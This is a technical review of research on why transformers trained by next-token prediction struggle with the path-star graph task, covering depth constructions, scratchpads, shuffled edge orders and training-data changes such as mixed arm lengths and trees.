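The first layer records both ends of each edge. The second adds, for each end, the nodes one step further out. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the distance covered by merging the sets of nodes reached so far. The last layer checks which neighbours have the target in their set.

On a path-star graph, the target is M − 2 steps from the correct leading node, and no other leading node can reach it. The look-ahead therefore identifies the correct leading node when 2^(k−3) is at least M − 2. With M = 9, 2^(k−3) must be at least 7, so the construction needs six layers. The table compares the methods on arms of different lengths.

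| Nodes per arm (M) | Lookups in sequence, walking | Lookups in sequence, doubling | Layers in the look-ahead construction | Lookups per token, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 40 | 38 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The theorem requires unmasked attention, so that an edge near the beginning of the list can receive information from edges near the end. GPT-Mini and GPT-2 Large have a causal mask, so the theorem does not guarantee that an eight-layer model of their kind could handle arms of 20 nodes. Frydenlund's doubling program does not guarantee this either, because it also needs unmasked attention.

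### Solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

All these constructions show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, as Frydenlund points out about the RASP programs. With five nodes per arm, finding the leading node takes three lookups in sequence. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, which is enough, yet its choice of leading node is still no better than chance. The failure on short arms must therefore come from the learning rather than from a lack of layers.

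On longer arms, depth may also be an obstacle. With 20 nodes per arm, a model that makes one lookup per layer needs 18 layers for the walk, and GPT-Mini has 12. To succeed in the forward order, GPT-Mini would have to learn some parallel method. In reverse order, it scored 99.8 per cent with the same 12 layers. Frydenlund expects the depth limit to appear on arms longer than those in training, since a solution computed inside the network will eventually need more layers than the network has. A model that works backwards, one token at a time, would avoid that limit, although it could still fail on longer arms for other reasons.

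Training can find solutions of logarithmic depth under other conditions. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on k-hop problems, using strings of 100 tokens. Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn, in line with the theorem. Models with four layers learned problems of up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16, the maximum tested.

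Each k-hop model trained on a mixture of problems with 0 to 16 hops. It could learn one hop from the easiest problems and then use that operation when learning two. The forward path-star task has no easier problems to start from. The k-hop experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture, so it doesn't show whether a six-layer model would have learned 16 hops from 16-hop problems alone.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove a result about learning, but only for a two-layer model without the extended look-ahead. They fix the first layer and train part of the second on examples of depth-first search. They show that the model then learns a search procedure that works on new graphs. It tries a branch, goes back when the branch ends, and writes every move as a token, including the moves into dead ends. As with the reversed path, each token requires little computation, because the earlier tokens record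 where the search has been.

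## Does a scratchpad help, and what must it contain?

A scratchpad is a series of intermediate tokens that the model learns to write between the prompt and the answer. It lets the model walk back from the target before it has to choose a leading node. For the running example, with start node 4 and target node 7, the training text after the prompt could be:

`# 7 2 8 4 = 4 8 2 7`

The hash marks the start of the scratchpad, and the equals sign marks the start of the answer. The scratchpad is the reversed arm, which needs only one inward lookup per token. The answer is still in forward order, but the model can now copy it from the scratchpad. To write the 8, it finds the 4 in the scratchpad and copies the token before it. Because every arm has the same length, it could also copy by position. The scratchpad adds M tokens to the output.

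If s₁, …, s_K are the scratchpad tokens, the training loss becomes

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}) \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_K, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

The second sum still includes the leading node, but the model can now predict it without any hidden walk if the scratchpad is correct. Teacher forcing guarantees a correct scratchpad during training, but in use the model writes the scratchpad itself, and a mistake there can carry over into the answer.

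### Scratchpads for a single arm

In the 2025 experiments, Frydenlund compared several scratchpads, using eight-layer transformers with a causal mask. Each run trained on up to 100 million fresh graphs, and most graph shapes had five runs with different random seeds. A run succeeded if the model, after writing its own scratchpad, got more than 95 per cent of answers entirely right. Without a scratchpad, no run succeeded on arms of five or seven nodes.

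Three of the scratchpads contain exactly the nodes of the correct arm:

- **Reversed:** 7 2 8 4.
- **Any order:** 8 7 4 2, or any of the other 23 orders.
- **Sorted by label:** 2 4 7 8.

With five nodes per arm, all three worked in every run. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on longer arms.

| Arms (D) | Nodes per arm (M) | Reversed | Any order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
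| 3 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 7 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 9 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

There are too few runs per shape to tell which of the scratchpads in the last two columns is better. The reversed scratchpad is clearly more reliable than either. With 12-node arms, the sorted scratchpad succeeded in 40 per cent of runs when there were two arms and in none when there were three or more.

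Once the model has the right set of nodes, their order hardly matters for the answer. Only one neighbour of node 4 is in the set {2, 4, 7, 8}, so the leading node must be 8. The model therefore fails with the sorted scratchpad mainly because it writes the scratchpad incorrectly. With four arms of nine nodes, the model answered correctly in every run when given the correct scratchpad, but in none when it used the scratchpad it had written.

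To train the any-order scratchpad, Frydenlund shuffles the arm's nodes and divides the target probability evenly among the nodes not yet written. For example, after an 8, the target gives 7, 4 and 2 a probability of one third each. This technique, called label smoothing, avoids treating one acceptable next node as the only correct one.

The any-order scratchpad trains the model on easier problems. Among the possible first tokens, 4 and 7 are in the query, 2 is one inward lookup from the target, and 8 is two. By learning to give the 2 some probability, the model learns the first step of the walk, which it can then extend to find the 8. Frydenlund calls this subtask decomposition, meaning that the training signal includes shorter versions of the full problem. The sorted scratchpad may help in a similar way, because label order is unrelated to order along the arm, so the next label sometimes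 belongs to a node close to the target and sometimes to one further away.

Since any order is acceptable, a model could always write the reversed arm and avoid the harder lookups. The reversed scratchpad worked on every shape in the table, so a model that had found this method should have succeeded on all of them. Frydenlund concludes that models do not find the reversed order unless they train on it directly. But the training procedure penalizes a model for settling on any one order. A model that put nearly all its probability on 7 as the first token would have a high loss, because the training target gives the other three nodes the same weight as 7. The result therefore shows that permitting the easy order is not enough under this training procedure, but not what a model would do if training rewarded it for using whichever order it found easiest.

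Frydenlund also trained models to write the arm forward twice, first as a scratchpad and then as the answer. An ordinary forward scratchpad would have the same problem as a forward answer, because its second token is also the leading node. So during training, Frydenlund replaced some of the scratchpad's input tokens with random nodes, which made the previous node a less reliable guide to the next. The models learned the task on arms of five nodes. On arms of seven, success fell to 75 per cent with two arms, 20 per cent with three and zero with four or five. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the random replacements from that of writing the arm twice.

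### Leading nodes paired with end nodes

Another set of scratchpads lists only the leading node and end node of every arm. With a correct list, the model only has to find the target and copy the node paired with it. Frydenlund tested four ways of arranging the pairs, each on graphs with two, three, four and five arms, with five nodes per arm. Five runs per combination gave 20 runs for each arrangement and 80 in all.

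| Order within each pair | Pairs sorted by | Running example | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading node, end node | Leading node | 5 6 8 7 9 3 | 2 of 20 |
| End node, leading node | Leading node | 6 5 7 8 3 9 | 1 of 20 |
| Leading node, end node | End node | 9 3 5 6 8 7 | 0 of 20 |
| End node, leading node | End node | 3 9 6 5 7 8 | 1 of 20 |

All four successes were on graphs with two arms. But in all 80 runs, the models wrote the right answers when given the correct list, so the failures came from errors in writing the list.

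For graphs with four arms, Frydenlund tracked accuracy on each scratchpad token during training. The models learned which nodes to list. Leading nodes share an edge with the start node, and end nodes occur only once in the edge list, so both can be identified without tracing an arm. The models also learned the sorting rule, which stays the same from graph to graph. When the pairs were sorted by leading node, for example, the models put all the leading nodes in the right places.

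They could not match those nodes with their partners. Given the correct earlier tokens, accuracy was one in four on the first partner, one in three on the second and one in two on the third, rising because the model ruled out partners that had already appeared. The last partner was always right, since only one remained. A model that guesses this way matches all four pairs correctly in one of 4! = 24 attempts on average.

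In the first arrangement in the table, the model writes a leading node and then has to follow that arm to its end, which takes three outward lookups on arms of five nodes. Each lookup has only one possible result, and the model doesn't have to choose between arms, but it still guesses. Frydenlund takes this as evidence that linking the edges is the hard part of the path-star task.

Every link in these lists spans the distance between a leading node and an end node, so the model never trains on a shorter one. The any-order scratchpad mixes long links with short ones, and the reversed scratchpad has no long links. These experiments suggest that a model can learn a scratchpad if every step is short, or if there are enough short steps for it to learn the longer ones from them.

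A scratchpad that lists every arm in full would make each step short. For the running example, with the arms sorted by leading node, it would be "5 10 6 8 2 7 9 1 3". The model could find the leading nodes from their edges to the start, then fill in the rest of each arm by looking up the next node outward. Frydenlund expects this to work but deliberately left it out, because the model would again use the Clever Hans cheat instead of learning to link distant nodes internally. This scratchpad is therefore a poor test of planning, though it might still suit someone who only wants correct answers.

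The paired lists may also have created a new obstacle. Frydenlund notes that the shortcuts for sorting and listing nodes seem to prevent the model from learning the links, but the experiment covers only one arm length and doesn't establish that the shortcuts cause the failure.

### Extra tokens without intermediate answers

A scratchpad gives the model more tokens in which to compute and more training targets. Pause tokens add only tokens in which to compute, because they are extra input tokens with no targets. The model can use them to process the prompt before it starts answering.

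*Semformer* (2024) tested pause tokens with GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large on path-star graphs. With four pause tokens, accuracy stayed close to chance on every graph shape, from about 50 per cent on the easiest to about 3 per cent on the hardest. The paper's own method also adds four tokens but trains them to represent the coming answer, and it scored above 99 per cent. Extra tokens alone were therefore not enough in this setting.

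Frydenlund attributes the failure to the lack of intermediate supervision, but cautions that these experiments used a fixed training set, which makes overfitting more likely. Pause tokens also cannot pass on results as written tokens do, because a pause token's input is the same whatever the model has computed. A chain of lookups therefore still has to fit within the model's layers.

### Why intermediate supervision can make learning easier

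Parity shows how intermediate targets can help. Instead of a single target for the whole string 1 0 1 1, a scratchpad can give the parity after each bit: odd, odd, even, odd. Writing odd as 1 and even as 0, the running parity is

$$s_i = s_{i-1} \oplus b_i,$$

where bᵢ is the next bit and ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The learner now needs to apply the same small operation at every step, with a training target each time.

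Hu and colleagues linked the difficulty of choosing the leading node to parity. Frydenlund cites a 2023 proof by Wies, Levine and Shashua of a large gap between recurrent networks with and without intermediate supervision on a class of tasks that includes parity. Kim and Suzuki established similar results for transformers in 2025. The reversed scratchpad provides this kind of supervision for the path-star task.

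According to Frydenlund, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) conjectures that transformers of a given size can learn problems that depend on a small part of the input, but struggle when the answer depends on information spread across many tokens, which the paper calls the globality barrier. In the path-star task, the chain from the leading node to the target has a gap if even one edge is missing. A reversed scratchpad divides the problem into steps that each depend on the last written node and one edge.

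The paper also proposes an inductive scratchpad, in which the model works out each new state from the previous one. Attention masking hides older states, so the model has less text to handle. This could help it with longer scratchpads and with problems unlike those in training. The reversed arm already has a suitable structure, because finding the node before 2 doesn't require knowing that the walk began at 7. A list of leading and end nodes lacks that structure, because finding the end of an arm takes several lookups and the previous pair doesn't help.

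### Scratchpads that search

The walk back never branches on a path-star graph, but on a general graph it can branch and reach dead ends, so the scratchpad may have to record a search.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives a construction for deciding whether one node can be reached from another, using an abstract model that can retrieve only a few earlier tokens at a time. The scratchpad records which nodes the search has visited and which it has found but not yet visited. Each round visits one new node, so a graph with n nodes takes at most n rounds, although a round can require many tokens. A path-star graph with five arms of 20 nodes has 96 nodes, while its reversed arm contains only 20, so the general method needs a much longer scratchpad. The proof shows that a solution exists, but not that training finds it.

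Some recent work trains models on less direct traces. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) uses traces that list partial paths with their running costs, followed by the shortest path. The answer repeats the best path found in the trace, much as a forward answer can copy a reversed scratchpad. After training, the models tended to backtrack before finding the cheaper route. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) adapts the star graph by replacing the direct path with a random walk, as a simple model of reasoning that explores, backtracks and restarts. The first choice in such a trace doesn't have to be right, but the model must eventually make progress instead of looping.

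A search can be hard for a model to learn even when its steps are written out. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on depth-first-search traces in directed graphs without cycles. Each model had to predict the next node from the edge list and a correct partial trace. Three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew.

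Larger models didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, they learned from fewer examples but used far more computation in total. Saparov and colleagues also split each search step into two tasks, first selecting a visited node with an unvisited neighbour and then naming that neighbour. Four-layer models again struggled as the graphs grew, and on graphs of up to 45 nodes, increasing the model's size didn't make learning easier.

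These results concern general graphs and models without a causal mask, so they don't directly predict how a depth-first scratchpad would perform on the path-star task. They do show that writing out a search doesn't reduce every step to a single lookup. At a dead end, the model has to compare the edge list with the nodes already visited to find a node with an unexplored branch. Ma and Sojoudi's proof that a two-layer transformer can learn such traces relies on carefully constructed training data that treats all node labels alike.

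## Is teacher forcing the cause, or is rebuilding the path the hard part?

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the forward failure on next-token prediction with teacher forcing. Frydenlund first reproduced the failure and later came to blame the construction of the task. Both sides accept that the leading node is hard to learn even on its own, as *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* also reports. They also agree that the cheat does its harm indirectly, by using up the training signal from the other answer nodes.

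Researchers disagree about why the one remaining token isn't enough. The query names the target and the prompt contains every edge, so the input has all the information needed to answer. In 2024, Frydenlund looked for the source of the difficulty by changing the prompt, the training samples and the architecture in turn, while still training on the whole forward answer.

### Keeping the arms whole and moving the query

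The first tests used the same setup as Frydenlund's test of reversed answers: a six-layer transformer, five-node arms, 11 runs per shape and a 95 per cent threshold. The model is decoder-only, like GPT-2, so a causal mask covers the whole sequence.

One change was to shuffle whole arms instead of single edges, so each arm's edges stay together and in order. The other was to put the query, "4 7", before the graph. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

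| What the shuffle moves | Place of the query | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edges | After the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single edges | Before the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole arms | After the graph | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Whole arms | Before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the arms stay whole, the causal mask isn't a problem, because the edges leading to "2 7" always come just before that edge. The model can copy the leading node from a fixed distance before the 7.

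The position of the query matters because of the same mask. If the query comes last, the model has to work out the leading node for every end node before it knows which one is the target. If the query comes first, the model can recognise the 7 as the target when it reaches it, and only that arm matters. This would fit the drop in success as arms are added when the query comes last, though one run in 11 still learned the task with five arms.

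When the edges are shuffled individually, placing the query early makes no difference, because the edge "8 2" that the model needs when it reads "2 7" may come later in the list.

All four settings use teacher forcing and allow the cheat, yet one of them never fails. A model can therefore learn the leading node from that node's training signal alone if the rule for finding it is simple enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan could accept this, because their search argument predicts no difficulty for a one-step rule. Keeping the arms whole means the model doesn't have to reconstruct them, so this setting can't show whether a model would learn to do so under teacher forcing.

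### An order that still requires linking edges

In 2025, Frydenlund introduced a shuffle without this flaw. The "causal-wise" shuffle repeatedly picks an arm at random and takes its next edge, starting from the centre. This mixes the arms together but keeps each arm's own edges in order:

`4 8 | 4 5 | 8 2 | 4 9 | 5 10 | 2 7 | 9 1 | 10 6 | 1 3 |`

The distance from the 7 to its leading node now varies from graph to graph, so copying from a fixed place fails. The model has to link edges, but the edge it needs to look up always comes earlier in the list. At "8 2" it can look back to "4 8" and record that this arm's leading node is 8. At "2 7" it can look back to "8 2" and copy that record. One rule covers every case, instead of the two that a fully shuffled list requires.

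The set-up was otherwise the one Frydenlund used for the scratchpads, with five runs per shape. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Nodes per arm (M) | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 7 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 40 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

With fully shuffled edges, no run beat chance by 10 percentage points. With the ordered list, many of the unsuccessful runs beat chance by that much, including four of the five on graphs with two arms of 12 nodes. More training might have improved them further.

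The ordered list also helped to rule out the possibility that the models failed only because nobody had found the right training settings. Settings can't be tuned on a task where every setting scores at chance, so Frydenlund tuned them on the ordered version. When he used the same settings on the fully shuffled version, the models still failed.

This is the best evidence that the cheat is not the whole cause. The models that succeeded still used the cheat for the later nodes, so they had the same single useful token to learn from as the models that failed, yet they learned to reconstruct short arms from it.

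The improvement also suggests that these models linked edges inside the list, because a walk back from the target that started after the last edge would be equally easy in either order.

However, the comparison is imperfect because ordering the edges also reduces the number of possible layouts and places edges near the centre earlier on average. With two arms of five nodes, there are 70 ways to interleave the edges, compared with 40,320 ways to shuffle them freely, and a model could memorise all 70. With five arms, there are about 3 × 10¹¹ ways to interleave them, and three of the five runs still succeeded, so memorising layouts can't explain the whole improvement.

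The mask does not explain the whole failure either. Success on the ordered list falls quickly as the arms get longer. When Frydenlund combined the ordered list with hiding some answer nodes during training, 60 per cent of runs succeeded on graphs with five arms of nine nodes, where hiding nodes alone never worked. The two changes seem to address separate obstacles.

### Overfitting and structured samples

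Some of the 2024 failures came from memorisation instead. In many runs, the loss on the training graphs kept falling while the loss on new graphs rose. Frydenlund reshuffled the edges at every pass through the data, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had not done, but this wasn't enough to prevent it. Lower learning rates, larger batches and stronger penalties on large parameters didn't help either.

Frydenlund traced the problem to the number of possible graphs. Even with only two arms of five nodes and labels from a pool of 100, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair a graph with a target. Almost no graph appears twice in a training set of two million, so the model almost never sees the same graph with a different target. Suppose the running example is the only training graph that contains both 9 and 10. The model can then learn to answer 8 whenever those two labels appear together. That rule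 is always right in training, but it ignores the target and is useless on a new graph.

The remedy was to add "structured samples", which repeat a graph in the same batch with a different end node as the target. The running example would appear once with the query "4 7" and the answer "4 8 2 7", and once with the query "4 6" and the answer "4 5 10 6". A rule that ignores the target must get at least one of them wrong. A graph with D arms can be repeated this way at most D − 1 times.

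When whole arms were shuffled and the query came last, using one structured sample per graph raised the success rate from 36 to 91 per cent with three arms, from 9 to 91 with four, and from 9 to 36 with five. When single edges were shuffled, the structured sample stopped the models from overfitting by memorising the leading node in every run with three or more arms, but none of those runs learned the task.

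Later experiments with fresh data support the same conclusion. In 2025, Frydenlund used a pool of labels the same size as the graph, which cuts the pairings for two arms of five nodes to 725,760. A run of 100 million samples therefore covers each pairing more than 100 times on average, in different edge orders. Every run still failed on fully shuffled edges. Overfitting makes the original task harder to learn, but the main difficulty remains without it.

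### Models without a causal mask on the prompt

If the causal mask were the main difficulty, removing it should help. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the prompt without a mask, so its representation of each edge can use information from all the others, and the decoder writes the answer from left to right. Frydenlund trained such a model with ordinary next-token prediction and teacher forcing.

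An encoder-only model puts the prompt and the places for the answer through a single stack of layers with no attention mask. Its training also differs in that each example reveals a random selection of the answer nodes, and the model predicts the hidden ones. If the 8 and the 2 are both hidden, the model can't get the 2 by looking up the edge from the 8. The model can still use the cheat for some predictions, but not all.

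The table gives the percentage of successful runs with single edges shuffled and five nodes per arm.

| Model | Structured samples per graph | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-decoder | 1 | 9 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-decoder | 2 | not possible | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only | 1 | 100 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
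| Larger encoder-only | 0 | 100 | 55 | 73 | 18 |
| Larger encoder-only | 1 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

The first row rules out the mask on the prompt as the only obstacle, since all 44 runs failed without it.

The next two rows contain nine successes in 77 runs. The nine successful models learned to choose the right arm despite having shuffled edges, teacher forcing, a forward answer and the cheat. Frydenlund points out that Bachmann and Nagarajan write in places that the cheat makes the true solution harder to learn, or perhaps intractable, and elsewhere that the leading node may become impossible to learn. The nine successes count against impossibility, but they fit the weaker wording well, since the other 68 runs failed.

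The larger encoder-only model is much more reliable, succeeding in 43 of 44 runs with structured samples. This shows that gradient-based training can find a way to link fully shuffled edges. The result is poor evidence against the original account, though, because hiding random answer nodes partly blocks the cheat, and Bachmann and Nagarajan would expect that to help. Frydenlund concludes that teacher forcing fails on the task only when combined with a causal left-to-right model. But that conclusion treats hiding random nodes as a kind of teacher forcing, even though it doesn't supply the next-token cheat at every step as ordinary teacher forcing does.

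The architecture also affects the results in ways that neither explanation accounts for. Frydenlund tried a model with one unmasked encoder for the prompt and another for the answer, trained in the same way as the encoder-only model. With one structured sample, it succeeded in 64 per cent of runs with two arms, 9 per cent with three, and none with four or five, well below the encoder-only model of similar design. This may be because only the encoder-only model can use the answer positions while processing the graph. It might write the target into the last answer position first and use it from there, but Frydenlund didn't test this.

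More layers didn't help everywhere either. The larger decoder-only model still failed in every run with single edges shuffled.

### The sensitivity conjecture and parity

Frydenlund conjectured that a single token is so hard to learn from because the task is sensitive, meaning that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. In the running example, replacing the 7 in the query with a 6 changes every answer node except the start, although the graph stays the same. Transformers are known to have trouble learning sensitive functions such as parity, which is as sensitive as a function can be.

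Hu and colleagues connected parity to the path-star task with a construction that turns any string of bits into a graph with two arms. The start node is 0, the leading nodes are 1 and −1, and the later nodes are pairs such as 2 and −2. Each bit controls one step outward. If it is 0, both arms keep their signs, and if it is 1, both arms switch signs. The string 1 0 1 gives:

- 0 → 1 → −2 → −3 → 4
- 0 → −1 → 2 → 3 → −4

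The target is always the last positive node, here 4. Two switches cancel out, so the arm that ends at 4 starts at 1 if the number of switches is even and at −1 if it is odd. The string 1 0 1 contains two ones, so the leading node is 1. Changing the last bit to 0 would make the arm to 4 run 0 → −1 → 2 → 3 → 4, and the leading node would be −1. Any method that always finds the leading node can therefore also determine the string's parity.

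The construction does little to explain the failures on short arms. An arm of M nodes encodes only M − 2 bits, so the smallest graph in the original experiments corresponds to the parity of three bits, which has eight possible inputs. Difficulty that grows exponentially with the length of the string can't by itself explain a failure at length three. The model also has to handle random labels and shuffled edges, which the reduction leaves out.

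The reduction supports the premise both sides share, that the leading node is hard to learn alone. But it also doesn't show how that node came to be the only useful training target, so it doesn't settle which side is right about the cause.

Direct tests have given the conjecture little support. Revealed answer nodes should make the output depend less on the target alone, so Frydenlund expected training with some revealed nodes to work better than training with none. In the larger encoder-only model with structured samples, both kinds of training did equally well with two, three and four arms. With five arms, success was 100 per cent with revealed nodes and 64 per cent without. In 2025, Frydenlund put several nodes of the correct arm in the query during training. This helped on small graphs, but a single node chosen at random from the arm helped more, which is the opposite of what the conjecture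 suggests. Frydenlund still leaves the conjecture open, because the extra nodes may have added too much noise.

Dependence on a single token can't be what makes the task hard, because models learn other outputs that depend on one token. Copying the 7 from the query into the answer depends entirely on that token, and models learn it almost at once. In reverse order, every answer node except the start depends on the target, just as it does in the forward order, and models learn that too. A better candidate is dependence on the target together with every edge between it and the leading node, which is closer to parity.

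### Too much supervision

Frydenlund's 2025 paper renames the problem supervision adulteration, meaning extra revealed information that diverts the training signal to a trivial subtask. It counts three things as supervision: the answer tokens the model must predict, the earlier answer tokens it receives, and the prompt. When the model has to predict the 2, teacher forcing supplies the 8 and the prompt supplies the edge "8 2", so the model can cheat with a single lookup. If any of the three were different, a single lookup would no longer be enough.

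The same idea applies outside graphs. Frydenlund cites an example from Chang and Bisk in which a model is trained on runs of consecutive numbers to teach it to count. The model can predict each number from the one before, so it never has to count anything.

Frydenlund's account of what goes wrong in training is close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's. In both, because the correct nodes are revealed, most of the answer only teaches the model to look up edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan look for a training objective that blocks this cheat, whereas Frydenlund argues that blocking it is unnecessary if the training signal also includes shorter versions of the full problem. Frydenlund attributes the failure to a task built to exclude these shorter versions.

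Frydenlund also denies that planning is the hard part. The scratchpads that paired leading nodes with end nodes failed even though the model only had to follow an arm, not choose one, so Frydenlund infers that the difficulty must lie in reconstructing the arm. That inference is sound if planning means choosing between options. But Bachmann and Nagarajan called this a lookahead task precisely because the model has to reconstruct the arm, so the two sides disagree here more about what "planning" means than about what the models fail to do.

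### Can success on a changed task refute the original claim?

Frydenlund calls the original claim and the conjecture about harder planning tasks "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Whether that is fair depends on which claim is meant.

Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted an example in which a good next-token predictor exists but ordinary training doesn't find it, and the original task is one for decoder-only models. Frydenlund's own experiments are among the best evidence for this, with no successes in 44 runs in 2024 and none in 40 in 2025. Success on other training data doesn't contradict that result.

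The evidence is weaker for the claim that teacher forcing is the cause. In Frydenlund's 2025 runs on the original kind of edge list, 39 of the 40 models learned the cheat. But ordering the edges makes the task learnable on short arms, even though the cheat is still available. Hiding answer nodes also makes it learnable, with no change to the edges. This is what one would expect if the failure requires both a cheat that absorbs most of the training signal and a reconstruction problem too hard to learn from what is left. Removing either condition can then be enough, so neither experiment shows that the other condition was harmless.

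Frydenlund's own explanation has the same weakness. Frydenlund concluded in 2025 that the task can't be learned without subtask decomposition. But the ordered edge list contains no shorter problems, and neither do the structured samples on which the encoder-decoder models occasionally succeeded. Decomposition may be necessary for a decoder-only model on fully shuffled edges, but the success of methods that provide it can't prove that it is.

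Frydenlund makes a strong case against the broad claim that next-token prediction is inadequate for planning. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that keep next-token prediction and teacher forcing and change only the training data, by varying the targets, mixing arm lengths or replacing paths with trees. Models trained in these ways can solve ordinary path-star graphs. Varying the targets worked in 3 of 20 runs even with the original prompt layout, pool of labels and fixed training set. A model can therefore learn the task through next-token prediction, at least on small graphs, if it has suitable training examples.

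Researchers disagree about how far the problem extends beyond graphs, and neither side has tested its view. Frydenlund expects it wherever a model has to rebuild a graph from shuffled edges and doubts that it affects other tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture about novels suggests that it does.

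## Which changes to the training data make the forward order learnable?

A small decoder-only model can learn the forward order by ordinary next-token prediction with teacher forcing if its training examples include easier versions of the leading-node choice. In 2025, Frydenlund tried adding these by naming a nearer node in the query, by mixing arm lengths, and by training on trees. Most of these changes worked on small graphs, but all became unreliable on larger ones.

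These experiments used the same set-up as Frydenlund's scratchpad experiments. A small eight-layer model trained on up to 100 million fresh graphs per run, usually with five runs per combination, and the success threshold was 95 per cent. The query came before the graph, and the pool of labels was only as large as the graph. The model failed on the plain task in all 40 runs.

### A nearer node in the query

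In the simplest change, the query names the start node and a node drawn at random from the rest of the correct arm. The answer is still the whole arm. At test time, the query names the end node as usual. The target arm of the running example, 4 → 8 → 2 → 7, now gives three training problems:

| Query | Answer | How to find the leading node |
|---|---|---|
| 4 8 | 4 8 2 7 | Copy the 8 from the query |
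| 4 2 | 4 8 2 7 | Look inward once, from 2 to 8 |
| 4 7 | 4 8 2 7 | Look inward twice, from 7 to 2 to 8 |

The second problem is the last step of the third, so a model that has learned to get from 2 to 8 only has to add the step from 7 to 2.

This helps because each step toward the full solution now lowers the loss, whereas in the original task only the last step does. Suppose the three queries are equally common and the model starts by guessing among the three arms, so its loss at the leading node is 1.10. Learning to copy the 8 lowers the average loss to 0.73, learning the single lookup lowers it to 0.37, and learning the double lookup lowers it to zero. Real training may not follow these stages so neatly.

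The Clever Hans cheat still works in all three problems, because the model can find the 2 and the 7 by looking outward from the previous node. Even so, 16 of 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes, and 12 of 20 succeeded on arms of seven.

Frydenlund also tried putting a random subset of the arm's nodes in the query, in random order. This was less reliable than naming a single node, which Frydenlund attributes to noise. Another possible reason is that a subset often contains a node close to the start, so the model can ignore the distant ones it will need at test time. For example, a query with both 2 and 7 lets the model find the 8 by one lookup from the 2.

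### Arms of mixed length

Varying M from graph to graph also supplies short problems. If the arms have two to five nodes, the correct arm is 4 → 8 in some graphs, 4 → 8 → 2 in others, and so on. The walks back from the target are the same as in the table above, except that here the arm ends at the node in the query.

All 20 runs succeeded when the training graphs had arm lengths of two to five. The test graphs had the same mixture of lengths, so the short arms made a high average accuracy easier to reach. But five-node arms made up about a quarter of the test, so a successful model must have solved at least 80 per cent of them, even if all its errors fell on them.

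With arm lengths of two to seven, only 4 of 20 runs succeeded. This is surprising because Frydenlund thinks varied targets and mixed lengths teach the same subproblems, and varied targets did much better on seven-node arms. Mixed lengths also change the size of the prompt and where the answer begins, which may make the lookups harder to learn, but the experiments don't test this. Using both changes together raised success from 3 of 20 runs to 8 of 20 with lengths of two to nine.

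Varying the number of arms did not help. Frydenlund mixed two-arm graphs with graphs of up to three, four or five arms, keeping every arm at five nodes, and none of these runs succeeded. A model that guesses is right more often when there are fewer arms, but the walk from the target to the leading node is just as long.

### Training on trees, testing on paths

In a split tree, some nodes on the way to the target have two children. One child starts a plain path, and the other leads to the target. Take an arm of six nodes:

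`4 → 8 → 2 → 11 → 12 → 7`

One split tree with the same nodes replaces the edge from 11 to 12 with an edge from 8 to 12, which gives two branches below the 8:

- 8 → 2 → 11
- 8 → 12 → 7

The model has to write out the whole tree, finishing one branch before it starts the next, and the target must come last. So the answer is "4 8 2 11 12 7", the same as for the path, but the model has to find several of its nodes differently:

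- **8:** The walk back from 7 goes through 12 and reaches 8 in two lookups. On the path it would take four.
- **2:** The 8 has two children, 2 and 12. One lookup from 7 leads to 12, so the 12 has to wait and the 2 comes first.
- **11:** One outward lookup from the 2 is enough.
- **12:** No edge leads outward from 11, so the cheat fails. The model has to return to the 8 and take the child it has not yet written.
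- **7:** The model can look outward from the 12 or copy the target from the query.

The choice at node 8 is a small path-star problem with two arms. The tree therefore trains the model on two shorter walks in the same answer, one to the leading node and an even shorter one at the split.

Frydenlund tested these models only on ordinary path-star graphs, and all 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes. Frydenlund presents this as a case where training on trees generalises to paths when training on paths fails, though one training graph in ten was an ordinary path-star graph. Every run failed when the model trained only on ordinary path-star graphs, so the trees must have made the difference.

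The other kind of tree that Frydenlund tried was the D-ary tree, in which a node can have up to four children. If a node has three children and the target lies below one of them, the model may write the other two branches in either order, so it is trained to divide the probability evenly between them. Only 9 of 40 runs succeeded, eight of them on five-node arms.

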